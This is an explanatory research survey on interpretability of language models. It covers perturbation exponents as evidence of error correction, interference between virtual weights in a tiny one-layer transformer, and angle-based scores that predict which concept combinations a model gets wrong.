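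### What the exponent measures

If the two directions break the plateau at angles α₁ and α₂ on their own, the breaking angle α of a mixture should satisfy

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

for some exponent p, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fit to the measured angles. Each fraction is the mixture's component along one direction, as a share of the amount that would break the plateau alone.

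Suppose each direction alone breaks the plateau at 20 degrees. If we rotate the activation by 20 degrees towards an equal mixture of the two, each direction's share is 0.71. The plateau breaks if the two shares, each raised to the power p, add up to at least 1.

| p | Sum for an equal mixture at 20° | Angle at which the mixture breaks the plateau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.00 | 20.0° |
| 2.42 | 0.86 | 21.3° |
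| 3 | 0.71 | 22.6° |
| 4 | 0.50 | 24.0° |
| Infinite | 0 | 28.9° |

When p is 2, the formula is Pythagoras's theorem. Only the total size of the disturbance matters, so any other perpendicular pair of directions in the same plane would work equally well. When p is above 2, a disturbance split between the directions has less effect than one concentrated on either. At infinite p, each direction has an independent threshold. The second row uses the average that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found for their best candidates. The preference they detected is mild, because a mixture has to turn only 1.3 degrees further in this example.

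The directions need not be equally sensitive. Suppose they break the plateau at 15 and 30 degrees. With p = 2, an equal mixture breaks it at 19 degrees, and tilting the second direction even slightly towards the first makes it more sensitive, so the second direction isn't a local peak in sensitivity. With p above 2, a slight tilt makes it less sensitive, so both directions are local peaks.

This matters for superposition because a response with p = 2 has at most one isolated peak in sensitivity (counting a direction and its opposite as one), however many features contribute to it. Adding up the squared components along those features always gives a quadratic form, described by a d-by-d matrix. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim make the related argument that this matrix has at most d nonzero eigenvalues and so can't favour more than d feature directions over all others. An exponent above 2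 removes this limit.

Finding an exponent above 2 also takes fairly large disturbances. For very small ones, the squared change in any smooth network's output is a quadratic form, so p is 2. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) uses a sensitivity measure of this kind. Directions built from differences between average activations scored 90.4% higher than random ones, and linear probes scored 37.6% higher. Both kinds of direction therefore affect the output more than random ones do, but a quadratic measure can't show whether a direction is a peak.

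### Results for six kinds of direction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used three kinds of direction as candidate features. The first kind, contrastive directions, are differences between average activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They built 33 of these, for 14 concepts such as gender and wealth, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. The second kind were the 33 most active entries from an existing SAE dictionary. The third kind came from MELBO, a method that searches for whatever direction changes later activations the most.

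The other three kinds were controls: random directions, principal components (PCA directions, along which activations vary most), and random-difference directions. Each random-difference direction is the average of 30 differences between unrelated activations. These are the most demanding control because they differ from contrastive directions only in lacking a shared concept.

| Kind of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
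| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |

The contrastive result is well separated from all three controls, but the MELBO interval starts at 2.01 and overlaps theirs. MELBO directions are the most sensitive an optimiser could find, so their modest exponent confirms that sensitivity and preference over mixtures are different properties.

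The contrastive figure comes from 318 of the 528 possible pairs, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim left out pairs with an overlap of 0.1 or more. Making two such directions perpendicular would distort them. For wealth and gender, the fitted exponent was 2.40, and the measured points were on average 1.2% from the curve. Moving an activation towards both poverty and femininity made the model write about a homeless woman, so at least this mixture had a sensible meaning.

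The SAE result seems to conflict with *Finding features in transformers*, where SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. But the March experiment measured how soon a direction breaks the plateau, while p compares mixtures with pure directions after dividing out each direction's own breaking angle. The model could therefore be no more sensitive to an SAE direction than to a random one, and still be more sensitive to it than to its mixtures. The choice of dictionary also matters, since Lee and Heimersheim found that directions from SAEs with fewer active entries had larger effects on GPT-2's output.

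The contrastive result held in five more models, one each from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Aya families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. This is reassuring because Janiak and colleagues had found Gemma to be an exception. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also varied the layers, the threshold, the measure of change and the source of the texts, which included Chinese Wikipedia and computer code. The mean exponent for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. They tested SAE directions only in Gemma.

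### When a mixture cancels itself out

The exponent p can exceed 2 without error correction. (The following calculation isn't in the paper.) Suppose the response is quadratic, but the changes that the two directions cause near the last layer partly cancel. A mixture then has less effect than either direction alone, so the fitted p is above 2. A cosine similarity of −0.11 between the two changes gives p = 2.42. If the changes reinforce each other, p is below 2.

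Even if cancellation and reinforcement are equally common, they raise the mean exponent above 2. For example, similarities of −0.2 and 0.2 give exponents of about 3 and 1.6, which average 2.3. The median would stay near 2, however, so the medians of 2.30, 2.19 and 2.16 are better evidence than the means. There is no obvious reason for cancellation to be more common than reinforcement across the 318 contrastive pairs, because which end of a concept counts as positive is often arbitrary, as with male and female.

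A more direct check would be to reverse one direction in each pair. This would turn cancellation into reinforcement, but p would not change if the response follows the fitted formula, which ignores signs. The published mixtures cover only the quarter-circle between the two directions with their original signs.

### Rotating away from the features

If the exponent p depends on how well a direction matches a feature, it should fall as the match gets worse. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took directions from 40 contrastive pairs and turned each one step by step towards a random direction. The median p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. This shows that the fitting procedure doesn't return 2.4 for every input, but the starting directions are still only guesses at the model's features.

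To start from known features, they used a small network from *A tale of three theories* (Vaintrob, 2026). Its input is a list of m numbers, one per feature. Two or three of them are 1 and the rest are 0, with a little random noise added. The network has to output the list without the noise. Its single hidden layer has fewer than m neurons, so the features have to share neurons.

Each neuron applies the function tanh³, which is almost flat around zero, so small disturbances nearly vanish. An input of 0.2 becomes 0.008, while an input of 2 becomes 0.90. Vaintrob also changed the loss to give more weight to the active features, so that a network couldn't score well by always outputting zero.

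Vaintrob trained networks on this task and found that random patterns of positive, negative and near-zero weights described the results well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim instead set each connection at random to 1, −1 or 0, used the same connections in reverse for the output, and tuned only the share of nonzero connections and two overall scaling factors. Their networks had 1,024 neurons and 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features.

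With two features on, they disturbed the input along pairs of inactive features. In the network with 8,192 features, disturbances along either of two single features broke the plateau at sizes of 4.1 to 4.3, an equal mixture of the two broke it at 4.7, and random directions broke it at 5.9. Across the three network sizes, the exponent for true features was between 3 and 3.4, and was highest in the network with the most features per neuron. The exponent fell towards 2 as the directions turned away from the features.

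When the directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true features, the exponent was only 2.3 to 2.6. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim conclude that the 2.3 they typically measure in language models is probably a lower bound, since contrastive directions are unlikely to match the model's features exactly. This is plausible if contrastive directions approximate features at all, but results from the small network can't establish that they do.

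Unlike in a language model, each feature in this network also has its own input entry, so the features share only neurons and don't overlap in the space where the disturbance takes place. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the exact values because the network has just two layers, on-off features and an unusual activation function. The network still shows that removing noise with shared neurons can produce an exponent well above 2, and that the test detects it.

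### Robustness without superposition

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss two other explanations. Plateaus may reflect a general robustness that models learn, as Chan had argued. Alternatively, normal activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and the layers may push perturbed activations back towards it. The model would then correct errors, but not by handling a fixed set of feature directions.

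Newer evidence supports some version of a return to normal activations. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) followed circles of constant length through the activations of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They measured how strongly the next few layers stretched or compressed each part of the circle. The layers compressed the space around real activations, which they describe as a basin. A stretched region usually formed a barrier between two real activations, but artificial activations with matching mean and covariance mostly shared one basin. In every model, the barrier was higher for a random real pair than for a random artificial pair at least 94% of the time.

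Artificial activations also appeared to drift towards the normal region. Real activations usually grow longer from layer to layer. Many artificial ones shrank at first, but after more layers their growth approached that of real activations.

These basins have some connection to concepts. In Llama, English, Chinese and Greek activations fell into separate basins. Finlayson and colleagues used this to switch the model from English to Chinese, moving each activation to the bottom of the neighbouring basin instead of shifting it by a fixed amount. On web text from outside the tuning data, the share of Chinese next tokens rose from 74.8% to 77.9%. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that the basins affect the model's behaviour.

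Basins could also explain an exponent above 2. A contrastive direction points from one group of normal activations towards another, so it may lead into a neighbouring basin, while a mixture of two such directions may pass between basins. The random-difference control doesn't rule out this explanation, because an average of 30 unrelated differences doesn't point towards any particular basin.

A model with fewer features than dimensions, all at right angles and each with its own threshold, would also have an exponent above 2. The experiment tested 33 contrastive directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so it doesn't show that the model favours more directions than a quadratic response could. In a post about the paper, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that they can't show computation in superposition directly, but argue that it requires feature-specific error correction,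 for which they have found evidence. The result makes computation in superposition more likely, but only to the extent that other kinds of robustness would have been less likely to produce the same result.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven open models. This finding concerns the layers' own outputs, whereas the plateau experiments measure how later layers respond to a perturbation added from outside.

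### Searching for features with the exponent

The test needs no labelled examples of a feature, only ordinary text and a direction to try. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim had hoped to find features by searching for directions with the highest exponent p. In preliminary experiments, which they haven't published in detail, this search found directions with high exponents that didn't otherwise behave like features. They now think an exponent above 2 is necessary for a feature but not sufficient. Cancellation may be one reason, since a search that maximises p could find pairs of directions whose effects oppose each other.

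## Interference in the connections of a one-layer transformer

Even a perfect method for finding features would not show how they affect one another, for example which ones lead a model to predict "France". When features overlap, the connections between them overlap too, and a model can end up with strong connections between unrelated features. This complicates the study of feature interactions through the weights, which seem the natural place to look because they stay the same on every input.

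### How connections come to overlap

Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described this problem under the name weight superposition in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. Take two layers with overlapping feature directions of length 1. Let uⱼ be the direction of feature j in the first layer, vᵢ the direction of feature i in the second, and Aᵢⱼ the strength of the connection the network needs from j to i. The network has to pack all these connections into one d-by-d matrix, W = Σ Aᵢⱼvᵢuⱼᵀ. The connection that W actually provides from j to i is vᵢ·Wuⱼ. This equals Aᵢⱼ plus a contribution from every other connection, which is

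its strength × the overlap between the two sources × the overlap between the two targets.

Suppose the network needs two connections, each of strength 1, from "Paris" to "France" and from "Rome" to "Italy". The directions for the two cities overlap by 0.3, and so do those for the two countries. The connection from Paris to France then has a strength of 1.09, because the Rome–Italy connection adds 0.3 × 0.3. The connection from Paris to Italy should be 0, but it is 0.6. Half of this comes from the Paris–France connection, whose target overlaps with Italy, and half from the Rome–Italy connection, whose source overlaps with Paris.

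The extra 0.09 at least has the right sign. When overlap between features still seemed always harmful, Olah noted that weights can reinforce one another in this way.

A virtual weight is the effective connection between two features, tokens or outputs, found by multiplying the matrices on the path between them. In the simplest case, one feature writes to the residual stream along one direction, a later feature reads along another, and the virtual weight is the inner product of those two directions. When there are far more features than dimensions, almost every pair has a nonzero virtual weight. An interference weight is a virtual weight that exists only because directions overlap and is useless or harmful to the model.

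### Strong connections between features that never meet

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) reports this problem in an 18-layer language model. The paper replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. One feature made the model more likely to name a game, but many of its largest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games.

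To see how common this is, Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features that were active on addition problems and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share joined two features that were never active together. Such weights have no effect on that text. They call this suggestive rather than conclusive, since a larger sample might contain tokens on which both features are active. The test is not very informative for large negative weights, because a feature is rarely active at the same time as one that strongly suppresses it.

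One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight V by a statistic of how the two features behave together. Ameisen and colleagues used two such scores. With aₛ for the source feature's activation and aₜ for the target's, they are

ERA = V × average of aₛ, counted as 0 wherever the target is off,

TWERA = V × (average of aₛaₜ) / (average of aₜ).

ERA stands for expected residual attribution. TWERA, its target-weighted version, gives more weight to tokens where the target feature is strongly active. A virtual weight of 5 between features that are never active together scores 0 on both. A virtual weight of 0.1 has a TWERA of 0.2 if the source feature's weighted average activation is 2.

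Many more of the game feature's connections made sense when ranked by TWERA. But the example with 0.1 also illustrates a problem Ameisen and colleagues found in their data, that many extremely small weights got high scores. The ranking then mostly reflects which features occur together, so it depends on the dataset used to measure this, as *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out. Both scores also give 0 to a connection if one feature always switches the other off, so they don't distinguish suppression from interference.

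Attribution graphs avoid most of the problem by describing a single prompt. Each node is an active feature, an input token, a possible output, or an error node for what the transcoder failed to reproduce. The strength of a connection is the source's activation on that prompt times the virtual weight, plus a contribution through attention. An inactive source contributes nothing, so two features that are never active on the same prompt can't be connected in any graph. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference weights was their team's primary motivation for studying attribution graphs.

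The drawback is that a graph explains only one output on one prompt. It also leaves out inactive features by default, though their inactivity sometimes matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features, and explaining a made-up answer means finding out why the "can't answer" features stayed off.

Restricting the analysis to a narrow subject also helps. When Ameisen and colleagues looked only at features active on two-digit addition, most virtual weights were easy to interpret. For instance, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed into features for sums ending in 5.

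### A toy model with a known answer

In a language model, nobody knows which connections ought to exist. Olah and colleagues therefore returned to the storage model from *Toy Models of Superposition*, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), and treated it as a set of connections instead of a way to store features. The matrix U = WᵀW holds the virtual weights from each input to each output. Since the task is to copy the input, a network with enough hidden dimensions would have ones on the diagonal of U and zeros elsewhere.

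The experiment used 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. This gives 100 useful weights and 9,900 that should be zero. If all feature directions have length 1, the typical size of those 9,900 weights is at least 0.2 by the Welch bound, so training can't make them all zero.

When they trained the model twice from different random starting points, the useful weights in U were clearly positive both times. The interference weights were unrelated between runs, so a pair of features with a large weight in one could have a small or negative weight in the other. With longer training, the useful weights agreed perfectly between runs, while the interference weights became more structured but still didn't agree. Anthropic researchers had seen a similar pattern in 2023, when they compared how features affected the output in two small language models. Training twice is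 too expensive as a routine test for large models, and it also requires matching the features of the two models.

Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference:

- Compare each virtual weight with its ideal value, the one it would have if training could set every virtual weight separately. The difference is interference.
- Set a virtual weight to zero and measure the loss. If the loss rises, the weight is real. If it falls or stays the same, the weight is interference.

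The two definitions can give different results. Suppose a diagonal weight should be 1 but training reached only 0.8. By the first definition, the weight contains −0.2 of interference, while by the second, the whole weight is real because removing it would hurt the network's performance. The definitions can also differ on the useful overlap between "December" and "Christmas". A network with room for every word wouldn't need this overlap, but removing it could still raise the loss.

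In this toy model the useful weights are mostly larger than the others, so a size threshold would separate them quite well. In the earlier language models, useful and interference weights overlapped in size. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues built a harder version with 128 features in 16 dimensions. It had to compute y = ReLU(Ax − 0.1) rather than copy its input, where A is a random matrix with about 200 nonzero entries out of 16,384. The two kinds of weight then overlapped in size, but only if training stopped before the model fully converged. Olah and colleagues describe the whole note as very preliminary.

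The harder version can be used to test the scores that take little compute. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it with one change, keeping the compressing matrix fixed, and compared ways of ranking the virtual weights. Raw size, ERA, TWERA and how often two features were active together all did much worse than two methods that use gradients of the loss. One of these methods trains a mask over the weights to learn which to keep, and keeping only its highest-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them.

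They also object to judging weights one at a time, as the second definition does. Two features might always be on together at equal strength, with weights of 1 and −1 to the same output. Removing either weight would change the output, so both look important, but removing both would change nothing.

### Expanding a transformer into its virtual weights

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) was the first paper to identify a specific interference weight in a trained transformer and measure its effect on the loss. It used a model small enough to expand completely. The model, trained on English text and computer code, has one layer, d = 256 dimensions, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters in total. It has no normalisation step, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices.

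They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added its errors back, so that the expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens plus 1,024 positions in the text. Multiplying out the matrices gives six families of virtual weights:

| From | To | Number of weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current token or position | Output score | 21.0 million |
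| Current token or position | Transcoder feature | 21.0 million |
| Transcoder feature | Output score | 16.8 million |
| Earlier token or position, through attention | Output score | 83.9 million |
| Earlier token or position, through attention | Transcoder feature | 83.9 million |
| Pair of tokens or positions | Strength of attention between them | 104.9 million |

There are 331 million virtual weights in total, over a hundred times the number of parameters, so training can't adjust them independently. For example, the 16.8 million connections from tokens to output scores all come from two matrices with about a million entries each.

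These connections between tokens and output scores are also the cleanest test case for interference, because each token and score has a known label. A strange weight between two transcoder features, by contrast, might only mean that the transcoder found the wrong features.

### The strongest connection from "IN"

The training text includes some paper titles in capitals, and the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". It predicts "E" because the direct path from the current token and position, attention, and the MLP all give "E" a fairly high score, although none of them ranks it first. The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", attention gives its highest to "ely", and the MLP gives its highest to "ATION".

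The largest virtual weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" anywhere in the training set. If training could set this weight independently of the others, it would only have pushed it down, so the weight must be large because it shares its matrices with other connections.

The weight raises the loss very little because the other paths nearly always give "utions" a low score. A positive weight to a wrong token with probability p can raise the loss by at most −log(1 − p), which is about p when p is small. If the model gives "utions" a probability of one in 100,000 despite the weight, removing the weight lowers the loss by no more than 0.00001. The loss therefore gives training only a very weak signal to correct the weight, especially if a correction would disturb useful connections.

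### Measuring effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure separately how much a weight changes the model's predictions and whether the change is for the better. They call the first effectiveness. It estimates the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the predictions with and without the weight:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Varₚ(a).

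Here a lists what the weight adds to each output score, and Varₚ is the variance of those additions when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability. (Adding the same amount to every score leaves the predictions unchanged and has zero variance.) For a weight w that leads directly to one output score, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½w² × average of s²p(1 − p),

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability of the output token.

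A source with s = 1 might have a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 and a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2. Where the source is active, the first weight contributes 0.00045 and the second 0.08, so the smaller weight is almost 180 times as effective. This is how the weight from "IN" to "utions" can be the largest and still be about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

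For each weight that leads to a transcoder feature, Turner and colleagues recomputed the feature without that weight. This method also detects weights that keep a feature inactive, which coactivation scores miss. They estimated the effectiveness of all 331 million weights on about 537 million tokens.

Helpfulness is the average change in loss when the weight is removed, so it is positive for a useful weight and negative for a harmful one. For a weight to a single output score, removal changes the loss on one token by

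log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))), plus sw if the output token is the one that actually follows.

With sw = 1 and p = 0.2, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.86 when the token follows and lowers it by 0.14 when it doesn't. The weight therefore helps on average if the token follows in more than 13.5% of such places. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so finding the sign of the average effect takes a lot of data. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens for their random samples. Only cases like "utions" are simple, because the token never follows and the weight can only hurt.

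The two measures are closely related. If the token in this example follows exactly 20% of the time, as the model predicts, the helpfulness is 0.065. That is also the exact KL divergence, which the effectiveness formula approximates as 0.08. So a weight to an output score can be harmful only where the model's probabilities are wrong. (Turner and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it fits their results.)

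### What the two measures reveal

Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the next few are also plausible endings in capitals. But effectiveness varies by a factor of ten billion with no gap, so any cutoff dividing the weights into two groups is arbitrary.

Raw weights are misleading for some features but not others. For a transcoder feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights lead to the Chinese full stop and pieces of Chinese characters, and they are helpful. A feature that responds to the ends of French words has its largest weights to Arabic script, and these are useless or harmful. Sorting this feature's weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, though some harmful weights stay mixed in with the helpful ones.

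A third feature is active almost only on line breaks in computer code. Position in the text has little net effect on this feature, even though its largest positive inputs come from positions, because the position inputs arriving directly and those arriving through attention nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant sum. The line-break token has only a weak positive weight, while spaces and other whitespace have the strongest negative weights.

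The most effective weights show how the feature works. On both line breaks and other whitespace, attention brings in evidence of surrounding code, such as the word "public". The negative weights then raise the amount of evidence required for the feature to activate on other whitespace, so it is active only on line breaks. A researcher who looked for the strongest positive connections would have missed the effect of these negative weights.

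Turner and colleagues also measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families, chosen to cover the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective weights barely affected the loss, those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

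### How many weights can go

If most virtual weights are interference, deleting them should leave a small set that people can read. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text held out from training. The full model's loss is 3.38 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms.)

| Weights kept | Approximate number | Rise in loss (nats) |
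| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. A rise of 0.07 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 7% less probability. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss far more at every level of removal. When only 1% of the weights remained, about as many as the original model has parameters, performance was much worse even when the least effective weights were removed first.

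A different ranking might allow more weights to be removed, so Turner and colleagues estimated how many are worth keeping. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% were dead. Tens of percent had helpfulness clearly above zero, which corresponds to tens of millions of weights in the full model.

The 47.6% figure may include many weights that are helpful only by accident, since average helpfulness is spread almost symmetrically around zero and an accidental weight has about an even chance of being slightly useful. The size of the benefit is more informative. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping the most helpful 2.43% of the weights (about 8 million) would preserve 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and keeping 13.6% (about 45 million) would preserve 99%. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so the real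 loss from removing many together could be quite different. Finding the right 8 million would also require measuring the helpfulness of every weight, which takes a lot of computation even for this model.

### Why the remaining weights may reflect the wrong units

Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would shrink the model much further. Helpfulness is already the most direct measure of a single weight's value, and too many weights are useful by that measure. They suspect the problem is the basis, meaning the set of tokens and features they drew connections between.

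Suppose 1,000 tokens can end a word and another 1,000 can begin one. If the model learns that a beginning follows an ending, this rule appears as a million connections between tokens. All of them are helpful, so no filter should remove them. If a feature for "a word has just ended" links the two groups, the same rule needs only 2,000 connections.

The transcoder isn't ideal either, because some of its features respond to several unrelated things. The four attention heads probably do too. Still, the explanation is a conjecture until someone finds a basis in which the same model becomes sparse. The model may really depend on many weak connections.

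Other researchers build sparsity in during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models with most weights fixed at zero. The circuits were easier to understand, but making the weights sparser reduced the models' capability. The LessWrong post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* applies the idea to the transcoder, where two features either have a connection or have none, so there is no need to choose a cutoff. Neither approach guarantees an accurate explanation. Turner and colleagues cite Drori's replication of the weight-sparse models, in which small, readable circuits could misrepresent how the model computed its answer.

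### What changes in a deeper model

The "utions" weight proves that interference weights can exist in a trained transformer, but the model's proportions may not hold in larger ones. The model's training loss was still falling when training stopped, so more training might have corrected some mildly harmful weights. Most transformers also have normalisation, which makes the strength of every path depend on the rest of the activation.

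In a one-layer model, only other contributions to an output score can outweigh an unwanted one. A deeper model could remove the unwanted contribution in a later layer, as the perturbation experiments suggest, or compute further features from it. Connections in a deeper model can also pass through several attention layers in a row, and most of them link learned features whose labels are uncertain.

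The measurements become impractical for large models. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which form hundreds of trillions of possible pairs. Researchers working on such models still rely on scores that take less compute, such as TWERA, which Turner and colleagues found to be quite similar to effectiveness.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested how useful TWERA is in practice. They studied two features that seemed to stand for green and were both active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. According to TWERA, the first fed mainly into features for numerical colour codes, and the second into features for naming colours. Suppressing the first didn't change the answer, but suppressing the second changed it from "Green" to "Red".

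They then collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, and scored it 0 for placing the right one first and 1 for placing it last, so guessing would average 0.5. Given examples of text that activated each feature, the model averaged 0.457. Adding the connections ranked by TWERA improved this to 0.381, and adding the tokens each feature promotes brought it to 0.355. The connections help show what a feature does, but are far from enough to identify it reliably.

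All these scores are averages over a sample of text. A weight like the one from "IN" to "utions" is nearly harmless as long as other paths outweigh it, but its average effectiveness doesn't show whether they still do on an unusual input. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

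## Predicting a model's mistakes from the angles between concepts

Most interference weights in the one-layer transformer did almost no harm on ordinary text. Interference could still cause mistakes on particular inputs, such as questions that combine two concepts with closely aligned directions. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the angles between concepts and used them to predict which combinations a model would get wrong.

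Lu and colleagues start from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a few active features from fewer measurements than there are features. An ideal decoder can recover the features exactly from noiseless measurements, even if their directions overlap. When there is noise, the theory guarantees accurate recovery only if the number of dimensions grows with the overlap among the relevant features. Lu and colleagues conjecture that language models decode imperfectly and therefore make more mistakes when overlap is high. The theory doesn't prove this, because a weaker guarantee doesn't necessarily mean more frequent errors.

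### The compositional interference score

If a combination involves n directions a₁, …, aₙ, its compositional interference is

CI = maxᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|.

Each direction's total is the sum of the absolute values of its cosines with all the others. The score is the largest total divided by n. Suppose three directions A, B and C have cosines of 0.6 for A and B, −0.2 for A and C, and 0.1 for B and C. The totals are 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.3 for C, so the score is 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

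Changing the cosine of A and C from −0.2 to 0.2 would leave the score the same, although a ReLU can remove negative cross-talk more easily than positive. The score also rises with the number of directions. If every pair has a cosine of 0.3, the score is 0.15 for two directions and 0.25 for six. A fair test therefore has to compare combinations with the same number of directions.

Lu and colleagues don't know the model's true features, so they estimate each concept's direction from simpler inputs:

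- SCAN is a set of artificial commands, such as "jump twice", that a model translates into sequences of actions. The direction for "jump" is the average activation at that word across training commands that contain it.
- A two-hop question might ask for the birth year of the author of *1984*. The two directions are the last-token activations for "author of 1984" and "birthyear of George Orwell".
- For a factual question in Spanish, one direction comes from the English version of the question. The others are the main directions along which activations vary on general Spanish text. These are at right angles to one another, so only their overlaps with the fact's direction affect the score.

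Computing the score doesn't require running the combined input, but Lu and colleagues chose the layer by checking the model's results on 10% of the examples.

### Why the cluster means have to go

Language model activations form clusters by prompt format and type of task, and the component shared within a cluster can outweigh the differences between concepts. For example, the activations (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), where the 3 comes from a shared prompt format, have a cosine of 0.9. Subtracting the shared part leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles. Lu and colleagues therefore subtract the mean of each activation's cluster before computing any angles.

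The results depend heavily on this subtraction. On two-hop questions in Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation between the score and a correct answer was −0.210 with it and +0.178 without it. Within each group of questions, higher scores went with lower accuracy either way. Without the subtraction, pooling the groups reversed this pattern because they differed in typical score and difficulty.

Lu and colleagues identified the clusters for this model by looking at plots of its activations, which leaves some room for choosing clusters that give good results. For other models they used an automatic clustering method, and the score still predicted errors.

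### How well the score predicts errors

Lu and colleagues trained small transformers with 8 to 64 dimensions on 4% to 80% of SCAN's distinct commands, always using 100,000 training examples. They tested two-hop questions on three language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using only questions where the model answered each step correctly on its own. The multilingual test covered ten languages.

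To measure how well the score predicts errors, they ranked the examples by score, highest first, and computed the area under the precision-recall curve. This area is roughly the share of errors among the examples inspected so far, averaged over the points where a new error turns up. For a random ranking, it equals the model's overall error rate. For SCAN and multilingual facts, the table shows the settings with the strongest and weakest correlations, excluding SCAN models that were nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

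| Test | Correlation with correct answers | Area, ranked by score | Area, random ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCAN, 12 dimensions, 4% of commands | −0.283 | 0.459 | 0.297 |
| SCAN, 32 dimensions, 16% of commands | −0.045 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Two-hop, Llama-3.2-3B | −0.210 | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| Two-hop, OLMo-7B | −0.146 | 0.836 | 0.786 |
| Two-hop, Qwen2.5-14B | −0.207 | 0.699 | 0.603 |
| Dutch facts, Llama-3.2-3B | −0.288 | 0.419 | 0.219 |
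| Chinese facts, Llama-3.2-3B | −0.081 | 0.650 | 0.587 |

The effect is consistent but small. A correlation of −0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether an answer is correct. Lu and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.855 for two-hop questions in Llama (the appendix gives its magnitude as 0.885), but that compares average accuracy across groups of questions with similar scores, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual questions. The score is useful for choosing which questions to test first, but it can't reliably predict whether the model will get a particular one wrong.

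In two further models, the score beat a random ranking in 19 of 20 combinations of model and language. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model, which was trained on a lot of Chinese, may retrieve some facts in Chinese without going through an English-like representation.

Predictions for whole categories of questions were less consistent. Across the two-hop datasets, the correlation with average accuracy was −0.61 in Llama but weaker and not statistically significant in OLMo and Qwen. Across categories of facts, the correlation was significant in five of the ten languages and slightly positive in Vietnamese.

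Angles measured in the middle layers usually predicted errors best. The median chosen layer was 5 of 10 for SCAN and 12 of 27 for multilingual facts, and the layer chosen for two-hop questions in Llama was 13 of 27. These may be the layers where the model has to represent both concepts at once, an interpretation Lu and colleagues call "suggestive rather than conclusive." In Qwen, which has 48 layers, the best layer for two-hop questions was 37, well past the middle.

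### Other reasons why close concepts might be hard to combine

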